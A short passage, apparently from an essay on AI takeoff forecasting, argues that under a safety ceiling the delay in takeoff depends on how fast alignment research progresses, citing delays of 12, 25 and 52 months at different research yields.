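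A ceiling would change what an observer can infer from takeoff duration. When companies have to slow down until their AI is safe enough, the delay depends on how quickly safety research succeeds. Gan's ceiling causes a delay of 12 months at the fitted yield, 25 months at half that yield and 52 months at a quarter of it. An unexpectedly long takeoff under such a ceiling could therefore indicate that alignment is going badly.
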